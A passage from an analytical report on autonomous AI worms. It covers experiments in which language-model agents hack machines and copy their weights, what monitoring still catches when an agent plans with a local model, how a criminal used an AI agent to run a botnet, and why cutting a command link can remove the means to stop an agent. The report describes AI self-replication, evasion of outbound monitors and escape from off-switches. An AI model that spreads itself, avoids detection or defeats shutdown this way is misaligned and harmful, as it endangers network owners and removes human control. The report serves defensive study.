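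| Palisade, Qwen models | None | The starting machine, then each new copy's machine | The target's address; sometimes weights from a public website |

Both teams told their agents to spread, so the results show what agents can do rather than what they are inclined to do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites later figures from the AI Security Institute, whose measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests. For now, the evidence is therefore more relevant to worms that people release deliberately than to agents that copy themselves on their own initiative.

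### Objections

Security specialists object mainly that nobody was defending these networks. The Toronto machines had no antivirus, detection software or active firewall. Palisade's targets each had one easy flaw and lacked the protective layers of a real deployment. They also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely expose them. The Star quotes Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, as telling the New York Times that AI systems "do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences".

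The Toronto results give Lahav some support. The worm made 659 failed attempts to take control, about 44 per run, and any of them might have raised an alarm on a monitored network. Guan and colleagues wanted to study the model's reasoning, and they write that the results do not measure whether the worm could survive active monitoring.

Guan and colleagues also made no attempt to hide the worm, to avoid helping criminals, and it left clear traces that monitoring software could look for. They argue that a future attacker could use the same reasoning abilities for evasion, which is plausible, but they have no results to support it. Hiding is a separate skill, and the worm might well have made mistakes in it too. When it found the weakness in a machine but failed to take control, the cause was faulty attack code or commands about two-thirds of the time.

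Another problem is that every machine in the test had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, which the researchers call a worst case. On a real network, the worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not break into. The researchers reply that the individual weaknesses were realistic because they came from standard catalogues of flaws and methods that attackers use. This addresses the objection that the test's details were artificial, but not how the worm would perform if only a few machines were vulnerable. Palisade gave its agents the target's address and thinks that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck in practice.

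Trevor Horwitz, a security officer quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, objects that real company networks are "messy", with inconsistent configurations and old systems. This could help or hinder the worm. An inconsistent configuration is often a weakness, and the worm was good at finding such mistakes. But it did worse with unfamiliar web applications and on Windows, and a messy network would contain more difficulties like these.

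Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit on AI security, thinks the worm matters more than Anthropic's much stronger Mythos model, because a free, general-purpose model was enough to drive the worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, was more cautious. He told Goldman he had no doubt that the capability is real, but he expected monitoring and access controls to change the outcome considerably. They can both be right, because such defences could limit how far a worm gets even if a free model is enough to drive it.

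These success rates will soon be out of date. Guan and colleagues expect fewer failures as small models get better at writing code. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to copy itself in all 25 runs, while its successor, which is the same size and runs on the same hardware, succeeded in 4 of 31.

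## What limits an agent that must run on the hardware it finds?

An agent that plans without a provider has to run its model on whatever machines it can get into. Most of those are much less powerful than the ones in the 2026 tests. The Toronto worm's model ran on data-centre processors, and the best local model in Palisade Research's tests ran on a dedicated one. If ordinary hardware can't run a good enough planner, cutting off the provider still helps considerably, even against an agent that could in principle do without one.

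Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for the lower limit on the hardware such an agent needs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes (small computers that bring streaming services to a television).

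### Memory, speed and ability

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that make up its weights. To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs all of them in memory. Cheap devices have little memory and need some of it for their ordinary work.

Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried running language models on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. A compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters fitted easily and wrote about 13 tokens, or roughly 10 English words, a second. The version with four billion parameters needed about 3.6 gigabytes, more than the 3 gigabytes available. An agent on a hijacked device would face the same memory constraint, and if it used so much memory that a TV box stopped playing television, the owner might well notice.

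The model that fit on the hardware was fast but not very capable. It followed simple rules and correctly converted "about a third" to 33 percent. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. An agent that invents devices will make little progress on an unfamiliar network. Saxton's test is only a rough guide to what models of this size can do, because it used six prompts in one evening on a model a generation older than the one Anthropic used.

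Zhou and Freeman ran a much larger model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, on 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold the model, so each ran a piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute.

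Even 26 billion parameters is small compared with the largest commercial models, which may have more than 5 trillion, Nolan writes. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion, according to the AI news site TensorFeed. It uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different ones. If each TV box held as many parameters as in Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.2 would need about 430 boxes.

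The loss of ability therefore depends more on the hardware than on whether the model is open. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 outperformed every other open-weight model in tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis and came close to the leading commercial models on several benchmarks for agents. At least when GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, an attacker with a rack of good servers lost fairly little capability by avoiding a provider. An agent that can only use hijacked hardware loses much more. Even with a data-centre processor to itself, Palisade's best local model succeeded less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 running on a provider's servers.

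In exchange, the attacker can bypass the model's safeguards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), noted this even though it found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models.

### What slowness gives defenders

An agent plans by writing, so a difficult job can use a great many tokens. A job that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 71 hours at 0.39 tokens a second. Saxton's computer could generate as many in a little over two hours, though with a far weaker model.

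The example is close to Anthropic's own estimate. The researchers estimated that the 26-billion-parameter model would take 71 to 150 hours to get a model running on one new device, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* ("The hole in AI security may be in your home", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. At 0.39 tokens a second, that is about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The estimate for a 9-billion-parameter model is 28 to 51 hours. Both estimates assume that nobody has tuned the software for speed, and neither includes the time needed to break into the device.

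A defender who patches a flaw or changes a password during the three days may ruin a plan the agent is still making. A human operator with a working channel would notice the change and try something else within minutes. An agent like this can still adapt after the channel is cut, which Stuxnet could not do when the plant changed, but it adapts much more slowly than an operator would.

The spread would also be much slower than WannaCry's. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days without interruption, going from one device to two million would take about nine weeks.

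How much this extra time helps defenders depends on whether anyone is monitoring the devices. At the same rate, a worm would be on only about a thousand devices after a month, but they would be spread across households that have no security staff. According to Huxiu, some home devices go unchecked for years, and their software updates arrive late if at all. A company that monitors its network could use three days to respond, but the owner of a TV box probably wouldn't know it was infected.

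Splitting a model across devices also makes it depend on the connections between them. The devices have to exchange results for every token, so if one loses its connection, the model can't run until another replaces it. Network segmentation that kept the devices from reaching each other would stop the planning, as it would on the weak machines in the Toronto test.

### Two million TV boxes

Criminals already hijack cheap devices in large numbers. A botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million. Huxiu reports that Anthropic estimated the same number of TV boxes, all running the 26-billion-parameter model as in the experiment, would together match about 40 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre processor.

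The arithmetic supports the estimate of 40 processors. Two million boxes make about 133,000 groups of 15, and at 0.39 tokens a second each, the groups would together produce 52,000 tokens a second. To match them, each of the 40 processors would have to produce 1,300 tokens a second. That is a plausible rate for an H100 that runs a model of this size and answers many requests at once. An H100 may be faster than that, in which case the boxes would match fewer than 40 processors.

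The estimate is probably generous to the attacker in other ways. It assumes that every box is switched on and belongs to a complete group. The researchers also linked their boxes over their own network, while hijacked boxes would exchange data over the internet connections of different homes, which would probably slow them down further.

The total computing power is also divided among many machines, so two million boxes would amount to 133,000 slow planners, each taking about three days to do the job in the example. They could work on many targets in parallel, but they could not combine to make one urgent decision quickly.

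Forty processors is not much computing power, given that the Toronto researchers used 30 to test their worm. An attacker who only wanted computing power would do better to rent it. Hijacked computers are attractive mainly because no single company can switch them all off.

### The copying test

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware the researchers tried. Zhou and Freeman contrast this with ordinary malware, which can't work out how to use an unfamiliar device. The experiment tested setting up a model on a device, which is a separate skill from breaking into one.

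Only one experiment tested the steps together. The researchers built a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and placed a worm on one. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that could direct the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to Huxiu, seven in the fifth. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

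The machines had an open port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). This is a large concession, because the Toronto worm failed most often at taking control of a machine. The first machine also had the worm's software on it from the start, but that matters less because every worm has to be started on some machine.

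The researchers ran GLM-5.2 on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. The working models it set up on the devices must have been smaller, and no small model had managed the whole process. A defender who cut the connection to that server would therefore have stopped the spread.

Only a model too large for cheap devices could complete the copying; the models that fitted on them could not. Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on how soon a model that fits on such devices can complete it.

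### The forecast

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. According to Huxiu, the researchers fitted a line to the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of selected open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The models' scores rose by about 13.7 points a year, and the researchers extended the line until it reached the level of GLM-5.2.

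The line accounts for 95% of the variation in past scores, but that doesn't guarantee the trend will continue. GLM-5.2's score is also an imperfect threshold because the index measures general ability. A small model could reach the same score and still be worse at long sequences of commands, which is where small models went wrong in Anthropic's test. The researchers call the date a rough estimate.

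An error in the threshold might not change the forecast date much, though. If a small model needed five points more than GLM-5.2 to do the same job, small models would gain those points in a little over four months at the trend's rate. Another of Anthropic's results suggests that small models might need less ability than the forecast assumes. According to Nolan, the first generation of copies completed the setup task 45% of the time, while later generations, which could read notes written by earlier ones, managed up to 84%.

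By early December 2026, nearly eight weeks after the forecast, nobody appears to have published a test in which a small model completed the whole copying process on such devices. Palisade's results from May are consistent with the trend, since the best small model it tested did better than an older one more than four times the size. But those tests came before the forecast and used a data-centre processor, so they can't confirm it.

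If the forecast is right, a model with nearly 30 billion parameters will still not fit on one TV box, and a group of 15 boxes may still take days to produce each plan. The danger would probably appear first on computers with good graphics processors, each of which could run such a model alone and much faster.

### Objections

The post quickly drew criticism. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) pointed out that the researchers had simplified the tests and removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, went further and wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He noted that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, which had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines had been "deliberately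 left unauthenticated". He argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. According to the Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right about the hacking, and largely right about self-replication, since GLM-5.2 never copied itself onto the devices. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Testing the steps separately is still useful because it indicates which obstacles remain. Before these experiments, it would have been reasonable to think that a 26-billion-parameter model could not run on TV boxes.

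Like the Toronto and Palisade tests, the experiments provide no evidence that a model would escape on its own initiative. This does not change the threat from criminals, who can tell a worm to spread. On this evidence, deliberate misuse by people is the nearer danger. It is also the more familiar one. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as "less novel than it seems", and Kimwolf's operators took over two million devices without needing a model that could plan.

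Saxton concludes instead that computing power is no longer the hard part and that what matters is what a model can reach. The first claim seems premature, because the model that ran quickly on Saxton's computer could not keep to a list of three devices, and the one on Anthropic's TV boxes would have needed days to plan a single step. The second claim is more persuasive. GLM-5.2 reached the other machines through a port that required no login, and closing such a port protects a device however good the model becomes, unless the model finds another way in.

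## What does watching outbound traffic still catch?

Closing open ports keeps some intruders out. To find the ones that get in anyway, defenders often monitor outbound traffic, which a single system at the edge of the network can do without inspecting every machine inside.

### How monitoring finds a channel

The simplest method is to check each connection against a list of addresses that defenders have linked to earlier attacks. This is fast and raises few false alarms, but it works only after somebody has found the attacker's server.

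The timing of connections can reveal a command server that isn't on any blocklist. Firewalls usually let machines inside a network open connections to the outside but refuse most connections in the other direction, so malware generally has to contact its server for commands. It does this repeatedly, often at a fixed interval. In March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's account to release malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The malware contacted its command server every 60 seconds, according to Darktrace's *When trust becomes the attack surface*. At that rate, an infected machine makes 1,440 connections a day, even if the operator sends no commands. Ordinary programs also check for updates on a schedule, so an analyst still has to look at where the connections go and which program makes them.

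The volume of outbound traffic is another clue. An office computer normally receives far more data than it sends, so if it sends out 50 gigabytes overnight, somebody may be copying the company's files. This check works no matter who or what planned the theft, but it raises the alarm only after some of the data has left.

Monitoring software can also examine the form of the messages. Gilvarg (2025), in *What We Do In The Shadow (AI)*, describes malware whose communications looked like traffic to an AI service. Gilvarg, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, concluded that this was a disguise and that the server's purpose was to give the operator full remote control of the machine. The messages lacked the parts that a request to a language model normally has. Akamai's customers were using 151 addresses for AI services, and the genuine traffic followed a similar pattern across all of them.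 Gilvarg advises companies to know which AI services their staff use and to flag requests to any others.

That advice is sensible, but Akamai's team found this malware while searching for malicious files that use language models, not by watching traffic. VirusTotal had already marked the file as malicious. Older variants date back to May 2025. The case is good evidence that a monitor could tell the false AI traffic from real AI traffic, but it doesn't show that any monitor had done so.

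### What disappears when the planning is local

An agent that runs its model inside the victim's network, and whose operator has given up contact with it, makes no regular check-ins, has no command server whose address could be on a list, and sends no requests to an AI provider. If monitoring covers only these kinds of traffic, the network will seem clean, much as Iran seemed to have no new Stuxnet infections in August 2010.

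An attack can do without an outbound channel only if the model runs inside the victim's network. If an attacker instead runs an open-weight model on his own server and sends commands to the victims' machines from there, he no longer depends on a provider, but those machines still need a channel to his server. Outbound monitoring could find that channel as easily as before.

Many criminals would also decide that cutting the link to their system isn't worth losing its reports and the ability to choose new targets. The attacks that security companies have documented so far suggest that most attackers keep the link.

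### What attackers used in 2025 and 2026

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with Gemini CLI, Google's agent for programmers, from 19 March to 21 April 2026. The man, who calls himself "bandcampro", controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and had access to its database. He typed requests in Russian, such as to list the machines online or the files on the doctor's computer, and the agent sent the commands. He wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the agent wrote the rest.

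On 23 March he moved his botnet to a new command server because firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the connections the old one relied on. So ordinary defences had worked, at least for a while. The agent summarised the old arrangement in a short guide, and in a new session he told it to study the guide and carry out the move. The new server was running six minutes later.

The whole move took longer than that. When he came back from a break, about an hour and a half after the new server started, no infected machine had connected to it. The agent eventually found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic, and he shut it down two hours and 40 minutes after giving the order, though his break accounts for much of the delay. He also controlled the old server throughout, which he could not have done after a takedown, so the logs don't show how quickly he could have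 recovered from one.

Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but have less impact, because an attacker may rebuild faster than defenders can respond. Everything the agent needed to set up the server again fit in three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes. The company advises defenders who remove a server to also block the traffic on the network and keep watching for machines that try to reconnect.

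This advice works only if the infected machines need a server, and these did. Each one checked the server for commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. Trend Micro thinks that, apart from this pattern, the traffic would be very hard to tell from ordinary web browsing. The agent made the server easier to replace, but the clinic's machines still depended on having one.

AI can also help write a botnet without helping to run it. *The Botnet That Shipped With Its Own AI Safety Warning Still Attached* (2026) describes TuxBot v3, which infects connected devices. Its developer used a chatbot to write the code and left the chatbot's disclaimer in the finished files. TuxBot had a live command server, like hand-written botnets.

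The more autonomous attacks are harder to judge. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which its Claude models did most of the work. *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that agents can now make decisions with "only minimal, occasional human input". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that this approach has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

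In some of these operations, groups of agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, breaking into several victims' systems at once and stealing data. One group of attackers collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used scheduled jobs to renew stolen tokens and copy files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement.

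People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

Claude runs on remote servers, so the agents' decisions had to reach the victims' systems from outside. The attack could continue while the operator slept, but it still needed a network connection. A victim who cut every connection would have cut off both the agents and the operator.

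Monitoring outbound traffic on a company's own network would still have missed part of the theft, because files that an attacker copies from a cloud service never cross that network. The company or the cloud provider has to watch the cloud accounts too. Anthropic counted six routes that a group of extortionists used to move stolen data out, only one of which was the command-and-control channel.

These cases come from a biased sample. Anthropic can report only on people who used Claude, and Trend Micro's logs are from a man who used Gemini, so an attacker with a local model would not appear in either source. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, so they show that some capable attackers still use a provider's model, but we can't use them to estimate what share of attackers do.

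### The provider as a second watcher

An attacker who uses a provider's model has to send the provider every request, and those requests show what he is doing. The provider may therefore see an attack being prepared, before any traffic reaches a victim, and can close the account. Anthropic closed the accounts in its cases and shared what it had learned with the authorities and, in some cases, the victims.

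A company's monitoring covers only its own network, while a provider may see the same person attacking dozens of organisations and can interrupt all of those attacks by closing one account.

The model itself may refuse to help. Bandcampro asked Gemini for a program that would scan a network and infect as many machines as possible. Gemini refused, although he had already persuaded it to help with many other tasks. Trend Micro reports that when he could not get around a refusal, he moved on to another task. A worm would have made him less dependent on the server that defenders could block, so this refusal may have mattered more than most.

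Providers miss some misuse, however. Gemini remained available to bandcampro throughout the month that the logs cover. Stolen access keys also make misuse harder to spot, because the provider sees the activity under the name of the customer who owns the key. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and an extortion group that used one victim's key for about three weeks. The provider can cancel a key once it or the customer notices the theft, but an attacker who has more keys can switch to another.

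A local model removes this check, since the attacker has no account to close and no outside company receives the requests. An organisation can replace part of it if the attacker uses a model that the organisation already runs. Oesch and colleagues recommend that organisations log and filter the requests to such models and the models' answers, and raise an alarm at unusual activity such as a sudden run of requests for code. This would not cover a model that the attacker brings in, because the organisation would first have to notice that it was running on its machines.

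### The signals that remain

Running a model takes memory, processing power and a large file, and each of these can attract attention. Local planning therefore adds some signals as it removes others:

| Signal | Remote-controlled malware | Agent calling a provider's model | Agent with a local model and no channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to a known bad server | Yes, if listed | Yes, if it has a listed command server | No |
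| Regular check-ins | Usually | Usually, if it has a channel | No |
| Requests to an AI provider | No | Yes | No |
| Stolen data leaving | If it steals | If it steals | If it steals |
| Model file arriving | No | No | Yes, unless a model is already there |
| Scanning for other machines | If it spreads | If it spreads | If it spreads |
| New traffic between machines | If it spreads | If it spreads | If it spreads or shares a model |
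| Heavy processor use | Seldom | Seldom | Yes |

Zhou and Freeman point out that the malware must also deliver the weights, so a file of several gigabytes arrives on a machine that may never have received one that large. Arntz (2026) writes in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, a post from the security company Malwarebytes, that such transfers and long-running traffic between devices could make the spread easier to detect.

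A large download is more suspicious on some devices than on others. A smart oven rarely needs to download several gigabytes, but a TV box does so whenever somebody streams a couple of films. A defender needs to know what is normal for each kind of device, and hardly anyone knows this about the devices on their home network.

The traffic between machines is more distinctive. The 15 TV boxes that shared a model in Anthropic's experiment had to exchange results about once every 2.6 seconds. An agent like that doesn't need to contact an operator, but its planning produces traffic as regular as a check-in for as long as the planning lasts.

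Scanning is an older sign of infection. A worm without a list of the devices on a network has to try many addresses, most of which will not respond. A printer that suddenly tries to contact every computer in the building is probably infected, whether or not an AI model is involved. Heavy processor use is another sign. It is easy to measure on a company's servers, where a machine that runs at full power all night without a scheduled job is worth investigating. On a household device, the owner might notice only that it has become slow.

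A monitor at the edge of the network can detect the first copy of the model arriving and stolen data leaving, but it misses much of the activity inside the network. A defender needs sensors inside the network or software on the machines to detect later copies of the model or one machine scanning another.

Households rarely have either, which may be why Anthropic addressed some of its advice to internet providers. Zhang Jiaxin, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), reports that the company suggests providers look for devices that receive model files of several gigabytes, traffic between devices that did not normally communicate, and a rise in scanning and outbound connections. Providers could then investigate the suspicious devices and collect malware samples. If they confirmed an infection, they could isolate the device and tell its owner to clean it.

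Internet providers are well placed to watch outbound traffic when a model is spread across several homes, because the traffic between those homes passes through their networks. They can't normally see what two devices in the same home send to each other. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of monitoring on a real AI worm, because nobody has reported one on household devices.

Confirming an infection before isolating a device is important. Suppose a provider serves a million homes, 100 of which have an infected device. Its test finds 90% of the infections and wrongly flags one in every thousand healthy homes. The test would flag 90 infected homes and about 1,000 healthy ones, so if the provider disconnected homes based on the test alone, more than nine in ten of them would have no infected device.

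Wang Liejun, a security specialist at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, told the newspaper that matching files against known malware would be of limited use against AI worms, whose behaviour changes. Wang wants defenders to ask why a device keeps scanning, why it is downloading a large model file and why it is making unusual connections. Any one of these might be innocent, but a device that does all three is much harder to explain away. Wang also thinks these worms can currently spread only to a very limited extent and that defenders need not yet treat them as a serious threat.

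### How much detection a company could lose

An example with invented detection rates shows the effect of losing one kind of detector. Suppose a company's outbound monitoring detects 80% of intrusions, and its internal monitoring, which covers the machines and the traffic between them, detects 50%. Suppose also that the two are independent, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Then 10% of intrusions (0.2 × 0.5) escape both, and the company detects the other 90%.

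Now an agent gets in that carries its own model, contacts nobody and steals nothing. The outbound monitor cannot detect it, and the internal monitor detects it only 50% of the time. The share of intrusions that go unnoticed has therefore risen from 10% to 50%, even though the internal monitor is as good as it was.

In general, if the outbound monitor detects a share *a* of intrusions and the internal monitor a share *b*, together they detect 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Losing the outbound monitor reduces this by *a*(1 − *b*), so the loss is greatest for companies with weak internal monitoring:

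| Internal monitor alone (invented) | With an outbound monitor at 80% | With the outbound monitor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% |

Real detectors are rarely independent. The same overworked analyst may read the alarms from both, and an intruder careful enough to evade one may well evade the other. In the extreme case, where the outbound monitor catches everything the internal one does, the example company's detection rate starts at 80% instead of 90%. It still ends at 50%, because only the internal monitor is left.

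A detection rate of zero is the worst case for the outbound monitor. An agent that has to download its model or that sends stolen files out creates traffic that the monitor can detect. If the monitor detected 30% of such intrusions, the company would detect 65% of them overall.

An internal monitor may get many chances to detect the same intruder. The Toronto worm made about 44 failed attempts to take control of a machine in each run. If we assume, for illustration, that each failure has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 59% over 44 failures and about 10% over five.

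## Does cutting the link also remove the means of stopping the system?

Closing a command-and-control channel also blocks any order to stop that the operator might send through it. Malware with its own plan then continues with its last instructions, even if the operator wants to call it off.

The FBI's clean-up of PlugX worked only because infected computers could still reach the address that researchers had taken over. If internet providers had blocked the address instead, the computers would never have received the command to delete the worm. Defenders who can take over a channel may therefore be better off keeping it open.

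### How WannaCry stopped

Cutting a link could remove the means of stopping WannaCry, the 2017 worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. *How to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) explains that the worm tried to connect to a particular web address before it damaged a machine, and quit only if the connection succeeded. Nobody had registered the address, so at first every attempt failed. The researcher who writes as MalwareTech stopped the outbreak by registering the address on the evening of 12 May, the day it began.

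MalwareTech did not know in advance what registering the address would do. Researchers often register the addresses that malware contacts, partly to count infections, and Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register this one. One theory is that WannaCry's developers wanted an emergency stop, but MalwareTech came to think the worm's check of the address was a "badly thought out" attempt to tell whether somebody was studying the worm in a laboratory. Whatever the check's purpose, the operators had left the address for anyone to claim, and it carried no orders from them.

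The stop's effect in England is hard to measure. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. Machines at another 21 trusts tried to contact the address, but nobody there was locked out. Either WannaCry infected them after the address was working, or their security staff were checking it. The stop may therefore have saved up to 21 infected trusts, or far fewer. It also protected an unknown number that the worm never reached. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), the health service's own review, concludes that the impact would probably have been greater without the stop.

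Security teams normally block a strange address that infected machines are contacting. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised against this in its *Ransomware WannaCry guidance for enterprise administrators* (2017), first published two days after the outbreak began: "Unlike most malware infections, your IT department should not block these domains." The agency told organisations to install Microsoft's patch and make sure their machines could reach the addresses.

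Many office computers reach the web only through a proxy, a server that passes on their requests. WannaCry did not use proxies, so on these networks it could not reach the web address that would have stopped it, and it went ahead with the attack. Stevens (2017) confirmed the cause by altering a copy of the worm to use the proxy. The altered copy reached the address and did not attack.

The NCSC's remedy was to have a server inside the organisation answer in place of the real site. The worm needed only a successful connection, so an organisation could stop it without giving infected machines internet access. This works only if someone has already worked out what makes the malware stop.

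For most of the first day, nobody knew that WannaCry would stop if it could reach a particular web address. Some trusts disconnected from the network linking NHS sites across England on their own initiative, because central advice had not come in time. This closed one of the routes by which WannaCry spread, and it removed no protection at first because the address did not yet work. Once the address began working that evening, infected machines that were disconnected could not reach it to trigger the stop. The National Audit Office does not report whether any trust lost files this way.

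The National Audit Office notes that trusts could have protected old machines, for which no patch was yet available, by isolating them from the rest of the network. Isolation keeps the worm out of a clean machine, but isolating a machine after it is infected may remove the only means of stopping the worm.

### Whether Stuxnet's operators could have called it off

Some accounts of Stuxnet suggest that its operators considered ending the campaign but the president overruled them. Langner thinks these accounts miss the point because the operators "simply lacked the technical capability to call the attack off". Nothing in the worm could disable the sabotage code once it was on a controller, even if the Windows computer used to program that controller could contact the command servers. To stop the attack, engineers at the plant would have had to reload the controllers with clean software from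 a clean computer.

The worm's operators could perhaps have prevented new sabotage by stopping the worm from loading its attack code onto more controllers. Langner accepts that they could have tried this, and an updated copy brought into the plant might have worked. Losing the command servers made even this partial stop harder, but the operators had never been able to stop the attack completely, even with the servers.

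Stuxnet also had an end date, which worked without a connection to the operators. Falliere and colleagues found that the later versions checked the computer's clock and quit if the date was after 24 June 2012. Such a stop works behind an air gap and after defenders have seized every server. But the operators had to choose the date before release and could not bring it forward on machines they could no longer reach. When Iran blocked the servers in August 2010, the worm still had 22 months to run.

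The date applied to the part of the worm that ran on Windows. If Langner is right that nothing in Stuxnet could disable the code on the controllers, sabotage already in place could have continued after the worm stopped spreading.

### Weapons that lose their link

Armed forces have the same problem with their own weapons, and they have strong reasons to want to be able to stop them. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. Some manufacturers have responded with drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. Others have added guidance that keeps a drone heading for its target after the link is lost. Jamming such a drone may not save its target, and it also prevents the pilot from calling off the attack if he sees that the vehicle is an ambulance.

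The American military also expects to face jamming. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" because US forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

The Pentagon's current policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no separate rule for lost communications. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

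A weapon without a link can't get operator input, so it has to break off the attack once it can't stay within its limits. If it can stay within them, the rule allows it to finish the attack without contact. The limits work rather like Stuxnet's end date, since the operator sets them beforehand and they need no link. In his commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, points out that the limit on area is new. He reads the rule as preventing the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

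The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles should not start choosing and attacking targets that no authorised person had selected. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has chosen. The 2023 directive cancelled and replaced the 2012 version, so this wording is no longer current policy.

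Dropping the sentence probably changed less than it seems. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so under the current directive it generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions are mainly supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against objects such as missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises as a loophole.

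Under the directive, a drone that only steers itself to a target its pilot has already picked counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if it has lost contact with the pilot. So the directive regulates who chooses the target much more tightly than whether anyone can still call off the attack.

Another change made stopping a weapon more dependent on the link. The 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were stationed with them, and Scharre notes that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that operators supervise over a network. If the network fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

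The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator guides by hand and "cyberspace capabilities", so it would not apply to a worm like Stuxnet. It binds only the Department of Defense, and Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

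Congress may add firmer rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require a way to intervene in or terminate an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Requiring manual control would still leave open how an operator could exercise it over a jammed link.

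### Hosted models and copied weights

A provider that hosts an agent's planning model can stop the agent more dependably, because it can refuse the agent's requests without anybody having to find the machines the agent has broken into. Cutting the agent's connection to the provider also stops the agent, because it can no longer plan.

However, the switch stops only the planning. Programs the agent has already installed on other machines may keep running, as the copied models in Palisade Research's tests could have.

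Downloaded copies of a model's weights have no shared off switch. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, and companies that host the model can cut off their own customers, but neither step affects a copy on somebody else's disk. If the copies run on many machines, somebody has to find and stop each one.

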